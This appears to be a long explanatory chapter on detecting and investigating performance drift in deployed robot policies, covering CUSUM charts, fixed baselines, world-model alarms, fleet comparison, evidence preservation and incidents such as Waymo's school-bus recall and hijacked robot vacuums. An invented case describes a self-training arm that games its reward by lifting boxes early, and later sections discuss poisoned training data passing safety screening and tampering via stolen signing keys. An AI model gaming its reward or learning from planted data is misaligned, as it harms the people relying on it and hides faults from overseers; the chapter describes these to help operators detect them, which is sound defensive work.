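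How much a robot's camera images change can be a poor guide to how much its performance changes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA on ten kitchen tasks with a simulated robot arm, and it failed in 12% of attempts under normal conditions. When they recoloured the walls blue, every camera image changed, but the failure rate was 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. They then cut the friction of the gripper's fingers to 3% of its normal value, as if the pads had worn smooth. This change did not show in the camera images, and the failure rate rose to 38%.

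Some visible changes do affect performance. Moving the camera by 5 centimetres and 5 degrees raised the failure rate to 37%. But an operator who monitored only the images would have been alerted to the blue walls and not to the fingers. Real robots face the same risk, because sensors, motors and contact with objects all change over a long deployment while the model stays mostly fixed (*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, 2026).

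Outcomes are therefore the better basis for an alarm, and inputs are more useful for explaining it afterwards. But the outcome log contains only what someone decided to measure. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, mostly involving language models, 53% were silent, meaning that no measurement in use looked abnormal. A sensor that counts boxes in the tray won't detect that the arm has started to crush them, but opening twenty boxes a week by hand would reveal the damage.

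### The trouble with a daily significance test

A manager with a good log might test every evening whether the day's failure rate is significantly higher than usual. At 5% significance, a healthy arm fails this test about once in 20 days. The chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. In a warehouse with 40 healthy arms, two will fail the test on a typical day.

The test also ignores results from earlier days. Suppose an arm normally fails 5% of its tasks and does 100 a day. Ten failures in a day would be significant, but eight would not. If the arm starts failing eight times every day, it can pass the test for 40 days in a row, even though 320 failures instead of the usual 200 would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

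No method eliminates false alarms. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* notes that the probability of an alarm approaches 100% if a chart runs long enough. The operator can choose how often false alarms occur, and a better method detects changes faster at the same false-alarm rate.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, in the 1950s for factory inspection. It keeps a running total that rises with each failure and falls slightly with each success. Hospitals now use it to monitor surgeons, whose results are also a long series of successes and failures. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) gives the calculation.

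The operator first picks two failure rates, the normal one and one that would be unacceptable. Here they are 5% and 10%. The score for each task compares how likely its outcome is at the two rates:

- A failure scores ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.693.
- A success scores ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054.

After each task, the new total is the old total plus the score, or zero if that would be negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 4.

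| What happens | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 |
| 5 successes | Would be −0.270 | 0 |
| 1 failure | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 successes | −0.216 | 0.477 |
| 1 failure | +0.693 | 1.170 |
| 2 successes | −0.108 | 1.062 |
| 1 failure | +0.693 | 1.755 |
| 20 successes | −1.081 | 0.674 |

About 13 successes cancel one failure. Five failures in a row raise the total from zero to 3.47, and a sixth sets off the alarm. More often, the total rises unevenly over a hundred tasks or more. A total of 4 means that the outcomes since it was last zero were about 55 times as likely at a 10% failure rate as at 5%.

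*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains that the floor at zero stops a good run from hiding a later decline. Without the floor, 1,000 normal tasks would take the total to about −17. If the failure rate then doubled, the arm would need about 800 more tasks to bring the total back to zero.

#### Choosing the threshold

At a 5% failure rate, the average score per task is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054, or −0.0167, so the total keeps sinking back to zero. At 10%, the average is +0.0207 and the total climbs. For a threshold *h*, a standard approximation gives

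tasks between false alarms ≈ (e^*h* − *h* − 1) / 0.0167

tasks until detection ≈ (*h* − 1 + e^−*h*) / 0.0207.

With *h* = 4, the first is 49.6 / 0.0167, or about 3,000 tasks, and the second is 3.02 / 0.0207, or about 150.

| Threshold | Average tasks between false alarms | Average tasks to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 960 | 99 |
| 4 | 2,970 | 146 |
| 5 | 8,520 | 194 |
| 8 | 178,000 | 339 |

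These figures are slightly too low because they assume that the total stops exactly at the threshold, when the last failure usually carries it some way past. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives formulas that allow for this overshoot. With a threshold of 4, the formulas give roughly 3,900 tasks between false alarms and about 160 tasks to detection. The simple approximation is good enough for choosing a threshold.

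Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection by only about 50 tasks. A warehouse with 40 arms, each with its own chart and 100 tasks a day, would have more than one false alarm a day at a threshold of 4. At 8, it would have about one every six weeks, but it would take three and a half days instead of one and a half to detect that an arm's failure rate had doubled.

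The operator can set the threshold by simulation instead of a formula. The hospital article recommends generating many series of outcomes at the normal failure rate, noting the highest total in each, and choosing the threshold that only, say, 5% of the series exceed. That percentage is the chance of a false alarm within a fixed number of tasks, which may be easier to explain to a manager than an average interval between false alarms.

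Pepelyshev and Polunchenko prefer a related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, for changes that come only after a long quiet period. After each task, it adds 1 to the previous score, then multiplies the result by 2 if the task failed or by 0.947 if it succeeded. A threshold of 3,000 guarantees an average of at least 3,000 tasks between false alarms, so the operator can set it without further calculation. In their test on share prices, the procedure did slightly better than CUSUM, but hardly by enough to justify switching.

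#### Harder tasks and other signals

If a warehouse gets a large order of glass bottles, failures will rise although the arm is as good as ever. Charts for surgeons face the same difficulty with very ill patients. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes the usual solution, which estimates the risk of each case from an initial period and adjusts the scores. If π is the normal chance of failure for a given object and the chart looks for a doubling of the odds, then

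failure: ln 2 − ln(1 + π), success: −ln(1 + π).

For a box with a normal failure rate of 2%, a failure adds 0.673 and a success subtracts 0.020. A bottle is more difficult to handle, with a normal failure rate of 20%, so a failure adds less (0.511) and a success subtracts more (0.182).

Forces and times need a slightly different chart because they are measurements rather than successes and failures. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes a version for physical systems that subtracts a fixed allowance from each deviation from the expected value and adds up the results. If an arm normally takes 12 seconds per box and the allowance is 0.3 seconds, a box that takes 12.5 seconds adds 0.2 to the total, and one that takes 12.1 subtracts 0.2. Someone watching the arm would not notice an extra half second per box, but the total reaches 4 after 20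 such boxes. Each extra chart adds false alarms, so a few well-chosen charts are better than one for every column in the log.

### Why the baseline must stay fixed

The 5% in the example is the baseline, the failure rate that counts as normal. Some monitoring software recalculates the baseline from recent data, which saves work but can hide slow drift. Suppose a gripper wears so that the failure rate rises from 5% by half a percentage point a month. A chart that compares each month with the one before shows only a half-point rise each time and may never trigger an alarm. After ten months, the arm fails twice as often, and 10% has become the new baseline. A chart with a fixed baseline of 5% would almost certainly have triggered an alarm long before then.

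A fixed baseline has to be an accurate estimate of the robot's initial failure rate. Ten failures in 200 tasks suggest a rate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. If the true rate is 7%, a chart set to 5% will raise an alarm every 500 to 600 tasks, even if the rate never changes. A hundred failures in 2,000 tasks narrow the interval to between 4.1% and 6.0%.

#### Resetting it on purpose

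After an alarm, the operator investigates and then resets the total to zero, but leaves the baseline unchanged. If the operator moved the baseline to the current failure rate because nobody found the cause, they would be manually accepting the drift as normal.

A designed update is a good reason to set a new baseline, because the old baseline is too lenient for a better policy. Suppose an update lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3%, and some months later the rate climbs to 6%. The old chart would probably take a long time to react, because its total rises on average only when the failure rate exceeds about 7.2%. A new chart set up to detect a rise from 3% to 6% subtracts 0.031 for each success and still adds 0.693 for each failure. With a threshold of 4, it gives a false alarm about every 5,100 tasks and detects the change after about 250 tasks.

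To reset the chart, the operator can close the old one and note the new version from the manifest. The old baseline applies until the robot has completed enough tasks to establish a new one, so the alarm keeps working throughout. A named person then approves the new baseline, and a new chart starts at zero. If the failure rate has risen, that person decides whether to accept the higher rate or ask for a rollback.

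Operators would also benefit from a chart that always compares the robot with its original acceptance tests, never with a newer baseline. Five updates that each raise the failure rate by one percentage point could all pass as tolerable, and only this chart would show the five-point total. For a policy that changes every few minutes, it may be the only sensible chart, because no version lasts long enough to have its own baseline.

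#### Where a monitor should keep learning

Jadhav and colleagues make a good case against freezing a different kind of monitor, the failure monitor, which uses the policy's internal signals during an attempt to estimate whether that attempt will fail. When the policy changes, those signals change too, and the monitor's estimates may no longer be accurate.

The team replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms. They measured how often a monitor gave a failing attempt a higher risk score than a successful one, where chance would give 50%. A frozen monitor scored 62% on its original task and 54% after a switch to another task or policy version. A monitor that readjusted its last layer after every attempt scored 66% after the switch but only 56% on the original task, so readjusting made it less accurate than the frozen monitor when nothing had changed.

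Even this monitor's ability to detect failures depended on which attempts it used to adjust its alarm threshold. It adjusted the threshold only after successes, with a target of false alarms in 10% of successful attempts. In one simulated set of tasks, it flagged 94% of the failing attempts. When the team let the threshold move after failures as well, the monitor flagged 29%. The target was then alarms in 10% of all attempts, so as failures became common, the threshold rose until most failures no longer set off an alarm.

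An operator can use both a monitor that predicts whether the current attempt will fail and a chart that counts failed attempts. The monitor can adapt to a new policy, but the chart should keep its baseline.

### Detecting change from prediction errors

The outcome of a task is known only when the task ends, and a person or a program has to judge it. A robot can give a signal sooner if it has a world model, a network that predicts what its sensors will measure next. A large gap between prediction and measurement suggests conditions that were absent from training.

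Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used this gap purely as an alarm. Their world model looked 16 steps ahead, and the error for each measured quantity was the average distance between prediction and reality:

*e* = (1/16) × Σ |predicted − measured|.

In one test, a 600-gram quadcopter flew around a square while someone hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked clearly at the blow and then returned to its previous level. A program could use such a peak to trigger an emergency stop. In another test, a simulated arm held a ball while the researchers tripled the gear ratio of its elbow. The overall error more than doubled and was largest in the speed of the elbow joint, where the fault was.

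Some changes were lost in the noise of the overall error but were usually visible in individual quantities. Domberg and Schildbach also caution that an error shows only that something unexpected happened, not what caused it or whether it is dangerous. A harmless gust and a cracked propeller might produce similar peaks in a quadcopter's error.

#### When the alarm also retrains the policy

A year later, the same two researchers, Domberg and Schildbach (2026), connected the alarm to the training program in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. Their system tracks two errors, one in predicted measurements and one in predicted reward. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the robot starts retraining its world model and policy while it keeps working. Training stops when the reward, the errors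 and several internal measures have settled.

A simulated four-legged robot lost two thirds of the speed in one hind leg and began to trip. After about four minutes of retraining, it walked steadily again. Another run never stabilised, and the system eventually ended it. A physical one-tenth-scale car that had learned to drive in simulation crashed into the walls of the laboratory track. Its driving became stable after about eight minutes, and after roughly 40,000 steps its reward was about as high as in simulation.

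Then the researchers put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car began to spin in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. But the average prediction error barely changed, because averaging across all the measurements hid a large error in the car's turning speed. The car learned to drive a little more slowly and stopped slipping.

For a rover on another planet, this is an attractive design. An operator in a warehouse gives up a good deal for it.

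An alarm normally gives someone a chance to look before anything else changes. Here the weights start to change as soon as it sounds, so the operator soon has two differences to explain, the socks and the new policy. A false alarm also retrains a healthy robot. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that the robot has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, which they call a dealbreaker for most real uses without further protection.

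The absence of alarms also does not show that conditions are normal. When the prediction errors fall again, someone may have removed the socks, or the world model may have learned to expect them. The system leaves out experience from before the change because it might contradict the new conditions. That helps the car adapt, but it removes the robot's own standard of what was normal. Like any moving baseline, the rolling mean follows slow changes. If a joint stiffened over several months, the mean could rise with the prediction errors, and they might never cross the three-deviation limit.

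An operator can recover most of the ability to detect gradual change by separating monitoring from learning. A frozen copy of the original world model can run alongside the learning one, so its prediction errors still measure the distance from the approved state. The robot should save its weights and the preceding minutes of data before any training starts. If the robot can stop safely, retraining can wait until a person has looked at the alarm. A chart of outcomes with a fixed baseline should be kept on a computer that the training program can't write to.

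### Comparing robots across a fleet

An operator with several similar robots can also compare them, since some causes of change affect the whole fleet and others affect individual robots. If one arm out of 40 starts dropping boxes, the likely causes are local, such as its gripper, camera or saved corrections. If all 40 get worse in the same week, the operator should first look for something they share, such as a new policy or a new type of cardboard. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) recommends pooling data from the whole fleet for this reason, and warns that robots running the same version of a model can make the same errors together.

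Pooling results from many arms also makes small changes they share easier to see. If 40 arms each do 100 tasks a day and fail 5% of them, they produce about 200 failures a day, and that number typically varies by about 14 by chance. A rise to a 6% failure rate adds 40 failures a day, which stands out within a day or two. On a single arm, the same rise adds one failure a day and would take weeks to notice.

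A single bad arm is hard to pick out from weekly failure counts because the counts vary by chance. A normal arm fails about 35 times in a week of 700 tasks, but the worst of 40 equally good arms will typically fail about 48 times. A technician who takes apart the worst arm every Monday will therefore mostly take apart healthy ones. Keeping a separate CUSUM chart for each arm avoids this, provided the threshold is set high enough to account for running 40 charts.

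The operator has to compare robots that do the same work with the same software, and neighbouring robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* did not necessarily meet that condition. Grouping the results by version, task and site helps. If one version fails at several sites, the policy is the first thing to check. If failures occur at only one site but across versions, the lighting or the goods there are worth checking.

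If an operator compares each arm only with the rest of the fleet, wear that affects every gripper at the same pace will go unnoticed, because the fleet's average shifts with it. The operator therefore also needs to compare the whole fleet with its fixed baseline. An arm that differs from the others while the fleet stays at its baseline probably has a local fault. If the whole fleet has moved away from its baseline but the arms still resemble each other, replacing one gripper won't help.

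## Finding the cause: update, tampering, learning, wear or surroundings

The first hour after an alarm is better spent making the robot safe and saving evidence than restarting it or installing the latest update, which is many people's first reaction. Either may get an arm working again, but a restart empties the working memory and an update overwrites files. It may then be impossible to find out what went wrong, and the fault may well come back.

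### Before the first restart

Safety matters more than preserving evidence. On most industrial arms, the emergency stop cuts power to the motors but leaves the computer running, so the working memory survives. Someone should then secure any load in the gripper and keep people out of the work area. If nothing else stops the robot, the operator should cut all power to it and write down the time.

The next step is to stop learning and updates, both on the robot and on any central computer that trains its policy. In a fleet like AgiBot's, a new version can arrive within minutes, so the operator should also ask the manufacturer to keep the version that was running when the alarm sounded. Disconnecting the robot from the network also stops updates, and is urgent if a stranger may be controlling it. Otherwise, it is worth photographing the version number and the list of logged-in users first, because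 an app may show them only while the robot is online.

Some evidence lasts for months and some is gone at the next power cut. The table starts with the evidence that disappears fastest.

| Evidence | What can destroy it | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, including the loaded weights | A restart or power cut | The manufacturer's diagnostic export, or at least photographs of versions and error messages |
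| Logs on the robot | New entries that overwrite old ones | A copy on another computer |
| Weights, settings, calibration, maps | Learning, an update or a reset | A copy of the whole disk |
| Server logs and cloud versions | The manufacturer's deletion schedule | A written request to keep them |
| Gripper, camera, lamps, goods | Cleaning, repair, the next delivery | Photographs, and removed parts in a labelled bag |

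The technician immediately computes a hash of the disk copy and records who made the copy and when. Anyone who later doubts the copy can compute its hash again and compare the two. Further tests should use a second copy, because some programs change a file just by opening it.

Clocks also need checking. Suppose a warehouse camera shows the first dropped box at 14:03, and the robot's log records an update at 13:59. The update looks like the cause, but if the robot's clock is six minutes slow, the update happened at 14:05, after the first drop.

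### Four questions

Once the evidence is safe, the operator can narrow down the cause by answering these questions:

1. Does the stored content match the manifest from the last day on which the robot worked normally? The current manifest is the wrong one to use, because after an approved update the content matches it perfectly and the update goes unnoticed. An attestation report, or a clean computer that reads the disk, gives a more reliable answer than the robot's own software.
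2. Does a valid approval cover every difference? A named person must have approved either this version or a learning process whose limits this version respects.
3. Do the old and current software produce different movements from the same recorded inputs? A difference counts only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same version.
4. If a technician swaps the software between two robots, does the problem move with the software or stay with the body?

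| Content matches? | Valid approval? | Movements differ? | Problem stays with | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | No | The body | Wear, damage or a faulty sensor |
| Yes | Not needed | No | The workplace, whichever robot works there | Changed light, goods or floor |
| Yes | Not needed | Yes | The robot's computer or its cloud service | A faulty computer, altered working memory or a changed cloud policy |
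| No | Yes, for this version | Yes | The software | A designed update with a side effect |
| No | Yes, for the learning process | Yes | The software | Drift from approved learning, possibly from bad data |
| No | No | Yes | The software | Unintended reprogramming, by tampering or by mistake |
| No | Yes | No | The body or the workplace | Wear or surroundings; the update is probably a coincidence |
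| No | No | No | The body or the workplace | Wear or surroundings, plus an unexplained change that someone still has to investigate |
| Either | Any | Yes | Partly the software, partly the body | Two causes at once |

The result in the third row can occur only if the test runs on the robot's own computer or the manufacturer's server, because identical files on a clean computer should produce the same movements. The answers also depend on the quality of the records. If the manifest doesn't list the camera software, for example, a change to that software will pass as a match.

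Remote control by a stranger fits none of the rows, because it can leave both the files and the policy unchanged. The evidence is then in the connection logs, and the odd behaviour should stop when the network is off.

This order also saves work, because comparing hashes takes minutes, a replay test perhaps an hour, and a swap most of a day. Inspecting the gripper pads takes one minute, so the technician may as well do that at the start, after photographing them.

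### Swapping software and bodies

Suppose arm 12 drops boxes and arm 13, of the same model, doesn't. The technician can test each arm's software on each arm's body, which gives four combinations. The technician moves the weights, normalization statistics, settings and saved memory together, but leaves each arm's calibration in place because it describes that arm's body.

Before the swap, the technician should list the software versions on every computer in both arms, including the small ones that drive the motors. One contributor to *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, a discussion among robot engineers, blames fleets with mixed versions for "most of the 2am mysteries" and recommends releasing the main software and the motor software as one tested pair. If arm 12 has older motor software than arm 13, swapping only the main software leaves that difference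 in place, and the result will look like wear.

Differences between workstations can also distort the comparison. If arm 13 stands under a better lamp, a difference in performance could come from the lighting rather than the arms' bodies. Industrial arms are hard to move, so it is usually easier to swap the lamps and use the same boxes at both stations than to swap the arms.

Detecting a fall in success rate from 96% to 84% takes 97 attempts on each side, by the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates. With the four combinations, each attempt counts twice, once in the comparison of bodies and once in the comparison of software. Running 49 attempts per combination gives each body and each software copy 98, for a total of 196. At two minutes per attempt, with both arms working at the same time, this takes a little over three hours, plus the time for the swap.

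If tampering is possible, nobody should install the suspect software on a healthy robot that is connected to a network. The technician can instead put the approved software on the suspect arm, which is the safer half of the test and the only half possible with one robot. If the arm then works normally, the software was probably the cause. If it doesn't, the body or the surroundings are more likely.

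### An invented case with two endings

In this invented case, arm 12 handles 100 boxes a day, 70 light and 30 heavy. Between the first and last days of one week, its success rate falls from 96% to 84%. The number of light boxes it delivers drops only from 68 to 66, while the number of heavy ones drops from 28 to 18. Most of the boxes it fails to deliver slip out of the gripper just after the arm lifts them.

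Worn pads would explain this. So would a policy that starts lifting before the fingers have a firm grip. A video of the failures looks much the same either way, but the swap test gives different results:

| Body | Software | Successes in 49 attempts, first ending | Successes in 49 attempts, second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 12 | Arm 12 | 41 | 41 |
| Arm 12 | Arm 13 | 42 | 47 |
| Arm 13 | Arm 12 | 47 | 41 |
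| Arm 13 | Arm 13 | 47 | 47 |

#### The worn gripper

In the first ending, the files match the manifest from before the decline, apart from one saved note that a supervisor had permission to add. In a replay test, the current software behaves no more differently from the old software than two runs of the old software do from each other, so there is no sign that the policy has changed.

In the swap test, arm 12's body succeeds in 83 of 98 attempts and arm 13's body in 94. If the bodies were equally good, a gap this large would occur about once in a hundred such tests. The two copies of the software do almost equally well, with 88 and 89 successes.

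The pads on arm 12 turn out to be smooth. New pads bring the success rate back to 96%. The technician then puts the old pads on arm 13, which starts dropping heavy boxes. This takes an extra hour, but it rules out the possibility that something else changed when the technician opened the gripper.

A week is very fast for pads to wear out, so Moreau, who approves the arm's settings, looks through the delivery records. A new supplier's boxes have a gritty coating, and arm 12 has handled nearly all of them. The grit wore down its pads, so the wear came from a change in the arm's surroundings. Arm 13 will need new pads too if it takes over that work.

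#### The approved learning process

In the second ending, the file for arm 12's small correction network has a new hash, and everything else matches. Moreau had approved nightly training of that network, for this task only, as long as each new version passed an automatic test. The robot has saved seven versions, each with a record of its parent and its training data, and all seven are within the limits.

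On the recordings, the gripper still goes to the right place, but the current version starts to lift a fifth of a second sooner after the fingers begin to close. In the swap test, arm 12's software succeeds in 82 of 98 attempts and arm 13's in 94 of 98, while each body has 88 successes.

The technician replays all seven versions and finds that the lift starts slightly earlier in each one. If the change had been sudden, it would have been quicker to test the middle version and then keep halving the remaining range, which finds the first bad version among 50 in about six tests. That method doesn't apply here because the change was gradual, so there is no first bad version.

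The cause is the reward, which counts a box as soon as the box leaves the conveyor. An earlier lift therefore earns the reward sooner, and a box that falls a moment later still counts. The automatic test missed the problem because it used only light boxes. Moreau had chosen to let the robot learn but had not chosen the early lift, so the change is both drift and unintended reprogramming. The remedy is to restore the earlier network and keep training switched off until the reward counts boxes in the tray.

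New pads might have helped in this ending too, by holding the boxes a little better during an early lift. A manager who replaced the pads first could easily have mistaken the improvement for proof that wear was the cause.

### An approved update with an unforeseen effect

In 2025, a software update changed how the driverless taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, behaved around stopped school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company broadly deployed the update in mid-September. It introduced a new way of predicting what other road users were about to do. The driving software already had a feature that kept the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while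 the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it; Waymo's monitoring picks up the event |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
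| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The cars received 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, and hit nobody. Although the company owns every vehicle and knows which software each one runs, it took 56 days from the first known event to repair the last car.

The cause would have been hard to find from a list of changes alone, because the release altered predictions but the fault appeared in an existing feature. The rising rate of one type of event was a better clue. For the same reason, a test that replays recordings has to include both the changed part of a robot's software and the parts that use its output.

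The school district in Austin, Texas, also reviewed footage from its own bus cameras after an incident in Atlanta. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the district had videos of 20 violations, counting from the first week of classes in August 2025. Waymo's first event dates from 22 September. If some of the videos are from August, either a few cars already had the new release or those violations had a different cause.

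### Two causes at once

On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus for what looks like a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped for the bus, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

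The wrong answer was an input to the car, not part of its stored content, so comparing files would not reveal it. But a full explanation may also have to include the software, because it requested the answer and acted on it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

On a warehouse arm, two causes can add up. If worn pads lower the success rate by five percentage points and an update lowers it by seven, the rate falls from 96% to 84%. Replacing only the pads would raise it to 89%, and an operator pleased with the improvement might stop looking for the second cause. It is safer to fix one thing at a time, measure again after each fix, and keep investigating until the rate is back at 96%.

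Some causes do harm only in combination. Suppose an update slightly loosens the arm's grip and the pads are slightly worn, but neither change would do harm alone. In a swap test, only the combination of arm 12's body and arm 12's software would do badly. Detecting this pattern reliably takes about four times as many attempts as detecting an equally large difference between two bodies, because the result depends on all four success rates and each has its own random error. With 49 attempts per combination, the test could easily miss it. Either replacing the pads or restoring the old software would fix the problem, so one technician could blame wear and another the update, both with good evidence.

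### A valid signature made with a stolen key

Suppose arm 12 has new weights with a valid signature in the name of Brandt, who approves releases at the manufacturer. The signature is dated on a Sunday when Brandt was on holiday. It shows that somebody used Brandt's key, but not who used it.

The operator should therefore call Brandt on a number that didn't come with the update. A genuine release also leaves evidence that is hard to fake later, such as a training record, test results, an entry in a public log and other customers who received the same version. The date in the signature proves little, because a thief with the signing key can usually write any date. If Brandt knows nothing about the release, the answer to the second question changes from yes to no, and the case moves to the table's row for unintended reprogramming.

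The manufacturer then has to work out when it last had sole control of the key. Every version signed after that is suspect, even if it seems to work well. Genuine versions should match the copies in the manufacturer's offline store. Restoring an earlier version on the arm isn't enough while the robots still accept the stolen key.

An update's arrival by the usual route is even weaker evidence. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists several robot vacuum cleaners whose older software accepted updates without an integrity check. On such a machine, the operator can't tell who sent an update from the fact that it installed.

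### Correct learning from bad data

A policy can learn something harmful from bad data even when the approved program trained it on the recorded data, within the approved limits. This is the most frustrating case for an investigator, because every record is in order.

A signed training record, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' system, doesn't rule this out, because the data may have been bad before training began. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that harmful training data for a language model can pass safety screening, so passing a screen is no reason to leave the data out of an investigation.

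The approved training program may contain a mistake. Bajaj describes one in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. One wrong line corrupted the calculation that adjusts the weights, while the usual measure of training error went down as normal. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with another developer's specification. Checking hashes would not have revealed it, because the faulty code was the official version.

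If the manufacturer has kept the parent version and the recordings, it can search for bad data by retraining. It trains one copy of the parent on half of the new recordings and another copy on the other half, then checks which copy has the fault. With 32 batches of recordings, five rounds of halving narrow the search to one batch. In practice the search takes longer, because training involves chance, so each round needs several runs, and because a fault may appear only when recordings from both halves are used together.

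Finding the batch doesn't show whether someone planted it. A tired worker who demonstrates a poor grasp and a saboteur who does it on purpose can leave identical recordings. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the account that uploaded the batch or similar recordings on robots that the same person used. Removing the recordings and retraining the policy is the remedy in both cases, but after sabotage the manufacturer also has to find out how the saboteur got access and close it off.

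### Three cases from homes and gardens

Owners of household robots rarely have a manifest or an attestation report. In three recent cases, the evidence came from other sources.

In May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his robot vacuum cleaner, a Deebot X2 from the Chinese company Ecovacs, make noises like a broken-up radio signal. The app showed that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. According to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*, Swenson took this for a glitch, changed his password and restarted the robot. It started moving again almost immediately, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker. Owners in other American cities reported similar incidents around the same time.

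The voice and the live view in the app left little doubt that a person was in control. Yet customer service at first didn't believe Swenson and kept asking for a video. Filming the app with a second phone would have taken a few seconds, and is worth doing before any restart if nobody is in danger.

How the intruders got in is less clear. Deccan Herald reports that Ecovacs found signs that a third party had tried email addresses and passwords on its customers' accounts, but no evidence that the credentials came from a breach of its own systems. Two security researchers had earlier warned the company about weaknesses in its products. So an owner could be sure of tampering without knowing which weakness to fix.

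In the second case, an engineer named Harishankar noticed that his iLife A11 vacuum cleaner constantly sent data to its manufacturer. He blocked those transmissions on his home network but left the connection for software updates open. The robot worked for a while, then would not turn on. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that, after a lengthy investigation, he found a remote command that had disabled it. He got it working again offline with his own hardware and programs.

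The engineer's examination of the machine pointed away from a worn battery, which would have been a natural first guess. Few owners could repeat that examination. The case also shows a problem with asking whether a change was approved, because someone at the manufacturer may have decided on it and even recorded it while the owner has no record of it. To the owner, such a change looks like tampering until the manufacturer explains it.

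In the third case, an outside researcher noticed the problem before any owner did. On 7 May 2026, Andreas Makris published a report on Yarbo's robots, which mow lawns and clear snow. In a public statement, Yarbo (2026) confirmed the main findings. The company had built in remote access for diagnosing faults, and customers could not properly see or control it. The statement did not establish whether anyone had misused this access on a particular robot.

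Some of the robots' software also restored certain files after someone deleted them, which Yarbo describes as protection against accidental damage. This would look like an intruder's work to an owner who removed a program and later found it restored. An investigator should therefore ask the manufacturer about such functions before drawing conclusions from a file that reappears.

Yarbo switched off the remote connections and promised a new system that would ask for the owner's permission and record who connected, why, under which work order and when. With such a log, an operator could check within minutes whether a support engineer was connected on the day a robot's behaviour changed. Yarbo also asked owners of offline robots to connect them briefly for a security update. This was sensible for most owners, but anyone who suspected tampering would have needed to copy the disk first.

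### When nobody can establish the cause

Some investigations end without finding the cause. Newer log entries may have overwritten those from the important day, or the manufacturer may have deleted the old cloud version. A fault may vanish after a restart and never return.

Waymo's school-bus problem remained partly unexplained a year after the fix. The Austin district told regulators that five of its first 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Most of the incidents had happened after the date by which Waymo said every vehicle had the fix. The fix may have been inadequate, or other causes may produce the same behaviour, as a remote assistant's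 wrong answer did in January. The regulator has yet to determine which. A warehouse with three robot arms can also be left unsure of the cause, since Waymo has detailed logs and a whole fleet to compare.

Bajaj distinguishes failures that go undetected because nobody installed a monitor that would have caught them from failures that leave no trace in any signal the system produces. If a robot arm doesn't log grip force, for example, the operator can add that log before the next failure. But if a tired demonstrator and a saboteur produce identical recordings, better analysis of those recordings won't tell them apart. The operator would need a new type of evidence, such as video from the room where people record demonstrations.

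The operator should record which causes the tests ruled out, which remain, and what evidence was missing, then choose precautions against the remaining causes. If tampering is still possible, the technician should act as if it had happened, installing approved software from a clean computer and replacing passwords and keys. If wear is still possible, the technician should fit new pads to the arm and recalibrate it. Taking all these measures at once makes it harder to learn which one worked, but by this stage getting the robot working matters more. The technician should keep the old parts and the disk copy in case the fault returns.

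The arm can go back to work at low speed, with light boxes and nobody within reach. How long these limits should last depends on how rare the fault was. To be 95% confident that the fault happens less than once in 1,000 tasks, the operator needs about 3,000 tasks without a repeat, or a month at 100 tasks a day. Those tasks have to include the conditions in which the fault appeared. Light boxes don't test how the arm handles heavy ones, so the operator has to bring heavy boxes back, with the arm still fenced off, before starting the count.

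If a fault could seriously injure someone, a month without a repeat isn't enough. The robot should stay behind a fence or out of service until someone finds the cause, or until a safety controller that doesn't depend on the policy makes the dangerous movement impossible.

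## What the law requires and what to ask of the manufacturer

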